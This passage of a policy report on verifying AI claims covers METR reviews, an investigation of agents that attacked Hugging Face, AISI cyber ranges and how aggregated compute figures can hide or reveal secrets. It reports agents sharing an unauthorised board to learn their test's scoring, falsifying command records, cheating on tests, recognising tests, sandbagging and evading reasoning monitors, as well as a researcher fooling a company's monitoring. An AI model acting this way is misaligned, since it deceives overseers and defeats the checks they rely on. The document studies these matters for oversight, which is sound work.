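Anthropic's weaknesses did become public. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled its monitoring systems with modest effort. Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes, which are comparable to a model's written reasoning. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise, and no other company in the report had agreed to one like it. Publishing only the most open company's flaws gives the others a reason not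 to be open. A rule that applied to every company would remove the disadvantage of being open.

METR acknowledges other weaknesses in the arrangement. Any company could withdraw without public notice before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and then left. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was hard to defend and not central to the assessment, and it was slow to object to redactions because it needed to stay on good terms with the companies.

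### Six days at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a different kind of review, an outside investigation of an incident that had already happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company had never released. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records at its offices.

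METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of visits, split over three trips between 29 July and 16 August. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had shared an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how an automated program would score their test.

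The investigators also checked whether the records they had received were complete. OpenAI had given them the messages on the board and transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about Hugging Face, they could match only 3 to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

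After the investigators wrote in their draft that they might be missing important events, OpenAI invited them back and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. With the larger set, they traced 93 of 100 random messages to a specific action and believed they had identified the agents behind another six. If they had received only the transcripts, they would not have known how much was missing. OpenAI presumably preferred sharing more records to letting METR publish such a serious limitation, so reviewers can have some influence even without legal powers.

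In the weeks after the attack, METR had set out what it thought a thorough independent investigation would need, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI provided some of it:

| What METR wanted | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had shut down |
| Complete transcripts | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
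| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour were outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation would cover, from 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to break into the company's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine activity outside the chosen dates, or assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to prevent another incident. A reader who knew only that outsiders had investigated the attack might assume they had looked into all of this.

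Another difficulty was that many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor role in the attack. The model made mistakes and sometimes described the attackers' behaviour too charitably, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. International reviewers would benefit from bringing a model from another developer, but a company might not want a competitor's model to read its records.

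The attackers had also tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had really run another. The investigators found only small tests of this, but they might have missed more skilful changes. Reviewers of AI records, like reviewers of other records, have to worry about dishonest officials, but they may also have to deal with records that the AI itself has falsified.

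OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from the investigators' report, apart from the general terms of their work. It let them quote 30 of the more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning in their private report. They paraphrased some of the others, using special brackets to distinguish the paraphrases from direct quotations. They stated at the top of the report that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

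### Evaluators inside the companies

METR has also agreed to investigate the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to have outside evaluators work inside the companies, instead of coming in for a particular review.

An embedded evaluator could hear about a problem before the company had decided how to describe it. In the Medicare case, an evaluator with access to OpenAI's incident records could have asked in August why nobody had told the Australian government. But a confidentiality agreement might have prevented the evaluator from warning it directly. An evaluator's usefulness therefore depends on whether they can search records without asking first and whom they are allowed to tell.

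The researcher's three weeks inside Anthropic, which METR described in March 2026, are a partial precedent. The researcher found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring in that time, but a permanent evaluator could also see whether the company fixed them.

### How independent is METR?

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, which removes the most obvious reason to please the companies. It does accept free use of their models, which was worth about $400,000 during the Hugging Face investigation, but the investigators needed the models to read the transcripts and could not have kept that value as income.

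METR's dependence on companies for access is a more serious concern. Of the 22 assessments on METR's list in September 2026, 19 were partnerships with the companies concerned, and the other three covered Chinese models that anyone could download. A partner company that disliked METR's conclusions could refuse to work with it again, and METR would lose the access on which much of its research depends. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack acknowledged that they had considered this risk when deciding what to write. They worried that harsh treatment would discourage other developers from asking for an investigation.

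METR also advises developers on their safety policies, and a few of its employees gave informal comments on early drafts of Anthropic's 2025 report before METR reviewed it. The Paris Agreement's code of practice might treat this as a conflict of interest. Such overlaps are hard to avoid while so few people have the right expertise, but a formal system should at least bar people who comment on a draft from judging the final version.

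METR's published work is still more critical than one would expect from an organisation that only wanted to keep its access. It said publicly that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, and it has described the flaws in its own agreements in unusual detail. But it accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews described here. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR decided that a model was too dangerous to use and its developer disagreed. The developer would then have the strongest reason to block publication, and an agreement like the one for the March review would allow it to do so.

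### If the host were a state

METR has needed to negotiate access only with companies, but for a national AI report, the government could also refuse. In Norland, the fictional state from earlier sections, either the largest developer or the defence ministry could stop reviewers from seeing the developer's training records, even if the other agreed. An international review team would need a treaty that settled in advance whether both would allow access.

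A state could also punish reviewers more severely than a company could. If METR broke a confidentiality agreement, a company could sue it or end the relationship, but a government could prosecute a reviewer for revealing state secrets. Reviewers facing prison would probably stay silent whenever they were unsure. The treaty should therefore guarantee their right to say publicly what they asked for, whether they saw it, and whether the missing information affected their conclusions. It would also need to protect them from prosecution for doing so.

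Interviews would also be riskier for employees. In a country that punishes dissent, an internal call for volunteers would give the authorities a list of people willing to talk to foreigners. Reviewers would need to choose the interviewees themselves and contact them privately, but a frightened employee might still repeat the official answer.

The choice of reviewers would be contentious. METR is based in the United States, belongs to an AI safety consortium organised by a US government agency, and assists the EU's AI Office. It may well be independent, but China would have good reason to doubt that its staff would keep Chinese secrets from the US government. A team from several countries, as in the Paris reviews, would be easier to accept, but it would also include more people who might pass information to their own governments.

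Public pressure might also have less effect on a state than on a company. OpenAI may have provided more transcripts because it wanted customers and regulators to trust its account of the attack. Norland might care less about its reputation, particularly if a secret model gave it a military advantage. If a state withdrew silently, it would be especially damaging because other governments would be relying on the review. The reviewers should name any state that withdraws, and they should formally record each claim they could not check, as chemical weapons inspectors do when a plant denies them the access they need.

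States have one advantage over METR as hosts: they can compel developers to answer, while METR can only send its checklist to companies that have already agreed to talk to it. Norland could pass a law requiring every developer on its territory to complete an assurance checklist, with fines for false answers and protection for employees who correct them. It could also give reviewers electricity and import records, which might lead them to a developer that had not answered.

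## Government and independent tests of capabilities and safeguards

METR took much of what companies told it on trust. Reviewers need less trust if they can run the model themselves, much as nuclear inspectors take their own samples. The UK and US governments already employ people to do this. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

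### What testers are allowed to see

AISI depends on voluntary arrangements with developers. It lists collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026. CAISI, under an earlier name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that covered major models before and after their release. The British and American institutes also agreed that year to test models together, and by December they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

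In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models at cyberattacks (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Foreign governments can test Kimi K3 without an agreement because its weights are public, but they cannot do this with a model that a Chinese developer has not released.

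Testers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive replies. If a model with its normal filters refuses to help with an attack, testers can't tell whether it could have helped, so they ask the developer to switch the filters off. They also ask to see the model's written reasoning, which can reveal cheating or deliberate underperformance. For its June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model, a "railfree" version and the unedited reasoning.

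Testers who use an API can measure how a model behaves, but they must trust the developer that it is the same model the developer will release or use internally.

Testers also often have little time. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release and tested it on five tasks. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final version. OpenAI had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said it had not changed any conclusion at OpenAI's request, but warned the public not to treat the test as formal oversight.

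The institutes don't publish everything promptly either. AISI measured how far open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the best closed ones, but kept the results internal and first published an analysis of the gap in summer 2026. A national AI report could cite such unpublished results, but other governments would need a way to see them.

### AISI's simulated break-ins

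AISI measures cyber capabilities directly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which involves a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates industrial control systems.

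The third range, Zero Energy, is harder. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. The model starts without login details and has to gain administrative control of the research network. AISI published the results on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The results on all three ranges include the following:

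| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
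| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur writes that the 11 attempts by GPT-6 Astra exclude one that an infrastructure fault cut short.

Some conditions in Zero Energy helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, there were no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's setup let the models start further inside it than AISI intended. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that bigger budgets, better tools or human guidance could have improved the results. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That description is fair for attackers who already have a foothold in the network, but because of the setup mistake, the test can't show whether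 the models could have broken in from outside.

A claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a network like this one is therefore measured, and AISI repeated the test 12 times.

### Why failure proves less than success

A government is more likely to claim that a model *cannot* do something, as Norland does about biological weapons. That is much harder to measure. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts, then

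chance of failing *n* times in a row = (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail ten attempts in a row about 6% of the time. One that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would fail all ten about 90% of the time, but an attacker who could make hundreds of attempts would probably succeed at least once.

The Cooling Tower results show how quickly a negative finding can go out of date. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed, AISI cautioned that the model had got stuck on ordinary office computers before its ability to attack industrial systems could be tested properly. A later version of the model, under the same name, completed the range three times. If Norland had reported after the first test that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, its statement would soon have been wrong.

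Weak prompting, weak tools or a low limit on tokens (the words or fragments of words that a model reads and writes) can also hide an ability. In a set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old and new models fairly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task would have to be for them to fail. On Zero Energy, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times that limit. The run cost only $168, so other governments can learn little from a test with a low token limit about what a determined attacker could do.

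Some models may also recognise a test and behave differently. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in an isolated test environment and tried to hide where it was, but the agent still named the institute and identified one of its operators.

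A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In an AISI exercise published in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform, and another team tried ten detection methods but could not reliably tell which models these were. Access to a model's reasoning can help detect sandbagging. In 2025, METR used an AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But this evidence will become weaker if models learn to leave their intentions out of their written reasoning.

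When a model fails a test, the failure is a measurement, but concluding that the model lacks the ability also depends on how hard the testers tried and on the developer's account of how it trained the model. Reviewers should therefore report a negative result with the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the budget.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers can also disagree about what counts as success. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's tasks than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one case it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

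| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures reliable.

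Suppose Norland had promised to tell other governments about any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Without falsifying any data, it could have used the first method to avoid reporting the model or the second to report it. Counting cheating as failure is the standard method, and it makes sense for a company that wants honest work from a model. For security, though, a model that breaks into the scoring system may be more worrying than one that fails the task. Governments would need to agree on the scoring method before anyone sees the results.

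METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it did not measure this directly. It relied partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

The Decoder reports that AISI found cheating in all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it checked, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of test runs. Capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure", according to the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). METR's new tasks include work that software cannot score. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests, its staff had to judge them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Expert scoring makes cheating harder, but it is slower and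 leaves more room for disagreement.

### The cost of testing people

Comparing people who have AI with people who don't is the most direct way to find out whether it helps people misuse biology. Between June and August 2025, researchers ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. In the results, published in February 2026, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the other group completed the core tasks.

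With about 76 people in each group, those percentages amount to roughly four successes against five. The trial gives no sign that AI helped people finish the whole series, but it was too small to rule out an important effect. By a standard calculation, researchers would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

The delay is an even bigger problem. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released more capable ones by the time the results came out. If Norland cited the trial in a report at the end of 2026, it would be using good evidence about models that its developers had already replaced.

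Automated tests are faster once they exist, but they take time to prepare and can go wrong. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and some models solved it the first time AISI used it. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the new internet controls and live monitoring that allowed most testing to resume by October. An international agreement would have to specify who is responsible if a review team's test harms somebody.

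### Do different laboratories get the same answer?

If a Chinese institute and an American one tested the same model, their governments would want the results to match. Government institutes have begun to study how to achieve this through a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. An exercise published in July 2025 covered AI agents and included tests of fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. The network was still discussing questions about measurement when it met in Seoul in July 2026.

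Separate tests have reached similar conclusions. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months implied by METR's results for software tasks. AISI and the security company Irregular also both found that GPT-6 Astra was much better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but they measured different amounts of improvement. On AISI's range, Sol never succeeded and Astra always did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, and that neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

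Even a single laboratory's results can vary. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of expert-level tasks, but in a later comparison it succeeded in 68.6%, against 71.4% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The gap between the two models was within the margin of error. If a pledge had set a threshold of 70%, only GPT-5.5 would have exceeded it, possibly by chance.

Laboratories seem to agree more on which models are stronger and how quickly models are improving than on exact scores. A review team could reduce disagreements by having two institutes run the same test independently and publish both results.

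### Testing a safeguard

A government's claim that a developer has a working misuse filter raises three separate questions:

| Question | How to check | Highest realistic level |
|---|---|---|
| Does the filter exist? | Send requests that it should block | Measured |
| Does it work under expert attack? | Give skilled testers time to try to defeat it | Measured, for one version and a stated amount of effort |
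| Is it on everywhere, all year? | Examine logs and make repeated checks | Documented, with some measured samples |

A public model's capabilities are easy to test, but the results are weak evidence of how well its safeguards work. In February 2026, AISI announced that it had developed an automated attack that worked against the best-defended AI systems. In October, it found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight biological models was effective, but that further training could undo the protection. Testers can show that a safeguard makes an attack harder, but they can't prove that nobody will defeat it.

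Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts, so the true risk could be higher or lower. Outside testers would need to choose their own requests, because a developer that already knows the requests can train a model to do well on them.

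Safeguards can also get worse when a developer updates a model. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had become less resistant to such attempts, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. A good test result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next version's safeguards.

The hardest thing to establish by testing is whether a filter is on everywhere, all year. If a developer switched a filter off for one week, a reviewer who checked on the same day every month would have less than a one-in-four chance of noticing, and might still miss it if the filter was off only for certain customers. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so testers whose accounts it flags might see a stronger filter than an ordinary customer would. Reviewers could get more realistic results by making unannounced checks from ordinary accounts in several countries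 and comparing the results with the developer's logs. They would still have to rely on those logs for the days and customers they did not test.

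## What totals reveal and what they hide

Reviewers who read a company's logs or test its models learn things the company won't let them publish. Aggregated disclosure can release some of this information as a total, much as countries include a confidential smelter's emissions in a broader figure. Statistical offices have the most experience with this. They publish the turnover of whole industries and have to stop readers from working out any one firm's share. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide to the offices' methods, warns that firms may refuse to answer or send in inaccurate figures if they stop trusting the office to protect their data.

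### How a rival can work backwards from a total

A competitor is the reader most likely to uncover a firm's secret figure, because it already knows its own. If a total covers two firms, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly. Statistical offices therefore normally require at least three contributors to a total.

Three contributors may not be enough if one firm is much bigger than the others. Some offices also use a dominance rule, which treats a total as unsafe if more than a set share of it comes from the largest firm or the largest few. This rule can also miss a problem. Suppose the limit is 90% for the largest firm, the total is 100,000, and the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000. The total passes, but the second firm can subtract its own 49,000 and learn that its rival's figure is at most 51,000, which is only 2% above the true figure.

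The p-percent rule, which sdcTools recommends, deals with this case. A total is unsafe if

total − largest figure − second-largest figure < p% of the largest figure

The left side is the combined figure of all the smaller firms. It is also the second firm's margin of error when it estimates the largest firm's figure, so the rule requires that margin to be at least p% of that figure.

Suppose that Norland, the fictional state from earlier sections, has three AI developers. Each made one large training run last year, and the runs used 3.5, 2.0 and 0.5×10^26 FLOP. Norland publishes only the total, 6.0×10^26. Each developer can subtract its own figure (all figures are in units of 10^26 FLOP):

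| Developer's own figure | What is left | What it learns about its largest rival | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.5 | At most 2.5 (the truth is 2.0) | 25% |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | At most 4.0 (the truth is 3.5) | 14% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | At most 5.5 (the truth is 3.5) | 57% |

The second developer gets the closest estimate. If Norland sets p at 15, the smallest developer's figure must be at least 0.525 to protect the largest, so the total fails. If it sets p at 10, 0.35 is enough, and the total passes.

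Statistical offices keep the value of p secret because knowing it helps a company estimate a competitor's figure. If the second developer knew that Norland had used p = 10, it could infer that the smallest figure was at least a tenth of the largest. Since the two add up to 4.0, the largest could be no more than 4.0 ÷ 1.1, or about 3.64, which is only 4% above the true figure. Dozens of governments negotiating p for an AI agreement could hardly keep it secret, so they would need to set it high enough to protect developers' figures even if p were known.

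Rivals may also know something about the smaller firms. If the second developer could guess the smallest developer's compute to within 50%, it could estimate the largest developer's to within about 7%. If the smallest developer published its figure, the second developer would know the largest developer's figure exactly.

If the largest developer consented to publication, Norland would have to protect only the other two. The closest estimate would then be the largest developer's guess about the second-largest, which is 25% too high, so the total would pass even at p = 15.

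### Countries with few frontier developers

Under the usual minimum of three contributors, a country with one or two frontier developers could not publish a total. Subsidiaries of the same company would count as one contributor.

Having more developers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose Norland had ten developers, of which two used 3.5 and 2.0×10^26 FLOP and the other eight used 0.01×10^26 each. The second-largest developer could subtract its own figure from the total and get an estimate of the largest developer's figure that was only about 2% too high. Frontier training is so expensive that many countries' figures would probably be this uneven. Only the United States and China are likely to have enough large developers for a safe and informative national total.

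Small countries could pool their figures, for example in a single total for the European Union. That would protect the firms better, but individual states made the pledges, and a regional total would not show which states had kept theirs.

Publishing related figures together can also reveal one that was withheld. In an example from sdcTools, a statistical office withholds the production of one part of an industry but publishes the industry's total of 56,600 and the figures for the other two parts, 47,600 and 8,002. Anyone can subtract to find the missing 998. To prevent this, the office has to hide a second figure, which statisticians call secondary suppression. Even then, if each hidden figure belongs to a single firm, the two firms can work out each other's.

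Norland's first national report would run into this problem. It already states that the largest training run used 3.5×10^26 FLOP. If Norland also published the total of 6.0×10^26, the smallest developer could subtract 3.5 and its own 0.5 and learn that the second developer had used 2.0. Norland could therefore publish only one of the two figures, and the size of the largest run would be more useful to governments worried about a single powerful model.

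### What companies and California have promised to publish

At a summit in India in February 2026, eleven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, voluntarily agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that policymakers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). This is one half of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The other half concerns testing models in more languages and cultural settings. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that risks ranging from child safety to loss of control were discussed informally at the summit but left out of the official outcome.

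The promise on usage data is loose. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, describes it as a pledge to publish "statistical insights", either directly or through international collaborations, so one chart might be enough to satisfy it. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, gives the deadline as the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. The consultancy expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework. Meta signed the commitments but has never filed a Hiroshima report, so it would need to start filing or find another channel. Outsiders will be able to check whether each company published something by the deadline, but not whether the numbers are right.

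Anthropic had begun to publish such data a year before the summit. By July 2026, it had issued six editions of its Economic Index, each based on millions of anonymised conversations with its Claude models, and had made the underlying dataset public. Researchers can use the dataset to repeat the company's calculations and track changes in how people use Claude at work. This makes the claims consistent, in the sense used earlier. But researchers cannot check whether Anthropic drew a fair sample of conversations or classified them correctly without seeing the conversations themselves.

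Aggregation works well for Anthropic's usage data because millions of people contributed, so no user can learn much about another by subtracting their own share from the total. This protects Anthropic's customers, which is also the aim of the New Delhi commitments, but a state that wants to hide one developer's training run in a total with only two others has a much harder task. Other governments also can't learn from usage data how much compute a developer used, or whether its filter blocked a request for help with a weapon.

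California's planned summaries are closer in subject to a national AI report. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and the legislature an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents, according to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the law does not require the office to count what it leaves out.

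The report will also leave out incidents that the office hasn't reviewed. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. The law doesn't require the annual report to cover developers' confidential summaries of internal risk, so readers may learn nothing about the models that outsiders find hardest to examine.

Readers can still check the report against other sources. They can compare its number of incidents with the number reported in the press, although many of those may not meet the law's narrow definition. They can also compare it with the annual summaries of whistleblower reports that the state's attorney general must begin publishing by the same date, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' guide, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. If the report listed no incidents but the summaries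 showed that several employees had complained about serious ones, legislators would have good reason to ask why.

The law applies to few companies, so anonymity may be weak. If the report describes two incidents, a developer that reported one will know the other probably happened at a competitor. Anyone who follows the news could recognise an incident as unusual as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Trends and compliance

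Totals are most useful for showing trends. If Norland's total rose from 6.0×10^26 to 12.0×10^26 FLOP in a year, other governments would know that its developers had reported twice as much compute. Norland should also publish the number of developers, since the total might have risen only because another company started to report.

Governments could also use totals in a collective stocktake. Under the Paris Agreement, they meet every five years to assess their combined progress without judging individual countries. They could do the same for AI with total compute and the numbers of large runs and serious incidents. Small errors wouldn't matter much, since governments would mainly need to know the direction and rough speed of change.

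Compliance is different because it depends on individual runs and models. Suppose Norland had pledged to keep every training run below 4×10^26 FLOP. Three runs totalling 6.0 could be 3.5, 2.0 and 0.5, which keep the pledge, or 5.0, 0.5 and 0.5, which break it. The total could prove compliance only if it was below 4.0.

Capabilities are harder still to combine. Adding up the biological knowledge of three models makes no sense, and a count such as "one model in 12 exceeded the threshold" leaves out which model it was and by how much. METR's pooled finding about four companies had a similar weakness. A pooled statement that uses "all" or "none" can apply to each member of a group, but someone has to check every member to support it. The IAEA made such a statement when it concluded that all the nuclear material in a group of countries remained in peaceful use.

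### Ranges, thresholds and delayed release

A state could give a range instead of an exact figure. sdcTools describes a proposal for statistical offices to publish ranges where they now leave blanks. Nobody had used it, partly because statisticians believed that most users preferred exact numbers. That objection is weaker for AI pledges, since governments mainly want to know whether a run was large enough to matter.

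The width of the range is a compromise between protecting the firm and showing growth in its largest run. If Norland reported that its largest run used between 3 and 5×10^26 FLOP, a rival that guessed the midpoint would be 14% too high, about as close as the second developer's estimate from the total. A range of 1 to 10×10^26 would protect the firm much better, but the largest run could grow from 1.1 to 9.9×10^26 without any change in the report. States should agree on the ranges in advance so that none can choose boundaries that hide an awkward increase.

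A threshold statement, such as "no training run exceeded 4×10^26 FLOP", is usually better for checking a pledge because it gives other governments the answer they need and gives rivals only an upper limit. The same form works for capabilities, and Norland's claim about biological weapons already uses it. However, each extra threshold reveals more. If Norland stated that its largest run was above 3×10^26 FLOP and below 4×10^26 FLOP, it would in effect be giving a narrow range. It would be safer to report only on the thresholds in its pledge.

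A state could publish exact figures after a delay. Norland might publish a range now and the compute of each run three years later, when the models would probably be out of date and the figures less useful to competitors. A developer or government that had given a false range would then have to admit it or lie again. To make the second lie harder, the state could file the exact figures under seal with the original report. The agreement should set the length of the delay, because a government with something to hide would otherwise keep extending it.

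Some information should stay confidential for longer. A good question from a biological weapons test could still help somebody build a weapon three years later, and a flaw in a filter could reappear in a later model. Delayed release is best used in addition to a threshold statement, because the exact figures would arrive so late.

### Certifying a total whose parts stay secret

Reviewers can confirm a total without publishing its parts. They would read each developer's records in confidence, make sure all developers had counted compute the same way, and add up the figures. They could also apply the p-percent rule before the government published the result. The total would then be documented, and other governments would have to trust the reviewers instead of Norland.

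Reviewers would not need to examine every part equally closely. If they checked the two largest runs in Norland but accepted the smallest developer's figure of 0.5 without checking it, and the true figure was 1.0, the published total would be about 8% too low, which might be accurate enough for a stocktake.

Reviewers would have to avoid revealing a developer's figure when they described their work. If they wrote that they had checked only the largest developer, which accounted for 58% of the total, any reader could multiply the total of 6.0 by 0.58 and get almost exactly that developer's figure of 3.5. They could write "more than half" instead.

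A certified total can still be incomplete, and correcting it could reveal confidential information. If reviewers later found a fourth developer and raised the total from 6.0 to 8.5, readers could work out that developer's figure of 2.5. Reviewers could avoid this by giving the corrected total as a range.

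## Checking a claimed training run without seeing the model

Reviewers who certify a national total have to trust the figure for each training run in it. The best evidence about a run is the model, with the code and data that produced it, but these are also the developer's most valuable secrets. Reviewers can still learn a lot without taking them away, by estimating how much computing a site could have done and by repeating samples of the training in a place from which only the result can leave.

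### Estimating compute from chips and time

The basic calculation is as simple as the one for emissions from coal:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The fictional state of Norland reported a run on 100,000 chips over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the same as Nvidia's H100, and utilisation was 40%, then

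100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5×10^26 FLOP

This matches Norland's claim, but only the developer knows the utilisation. At 20% the run would have used 1.7×10^26 FLOP, and at 50% it would have used 4.3×10^26. If Norland had pledged to stay below 4×10^26, it would have broken the pledge at any utilisation above about 46%. An H100 also does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an agreement has to state how to count each kind of operation.

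Other records can narrow the range or show that something is wrong:

| Evidence | What reviewers learn | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | Number and type of chips | Chips from other sellers, or chips kept elsewhere |
| Power bills | How long the site ran at high load | Chips that were answering customers' questions |
| Site visits | How many chips are there now | Chips that arrived or left after the run |
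| Satellite images | When the site was ready, and the rough size of its power and cooling equipment | A large building that is half empty |

An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. If the power bills show that the site never drew more than 50 megawatts, Norland's account can't be right. If its suppliers delivered only 60,000 chips, the run could not have exceeded 2.6×10^26 FLOP even at 50% utilisation. These checks work best against a state that exaggerates. A state that wants to appear to have kept its pledge would more likely report the correct number of chips and understate their utilisation.

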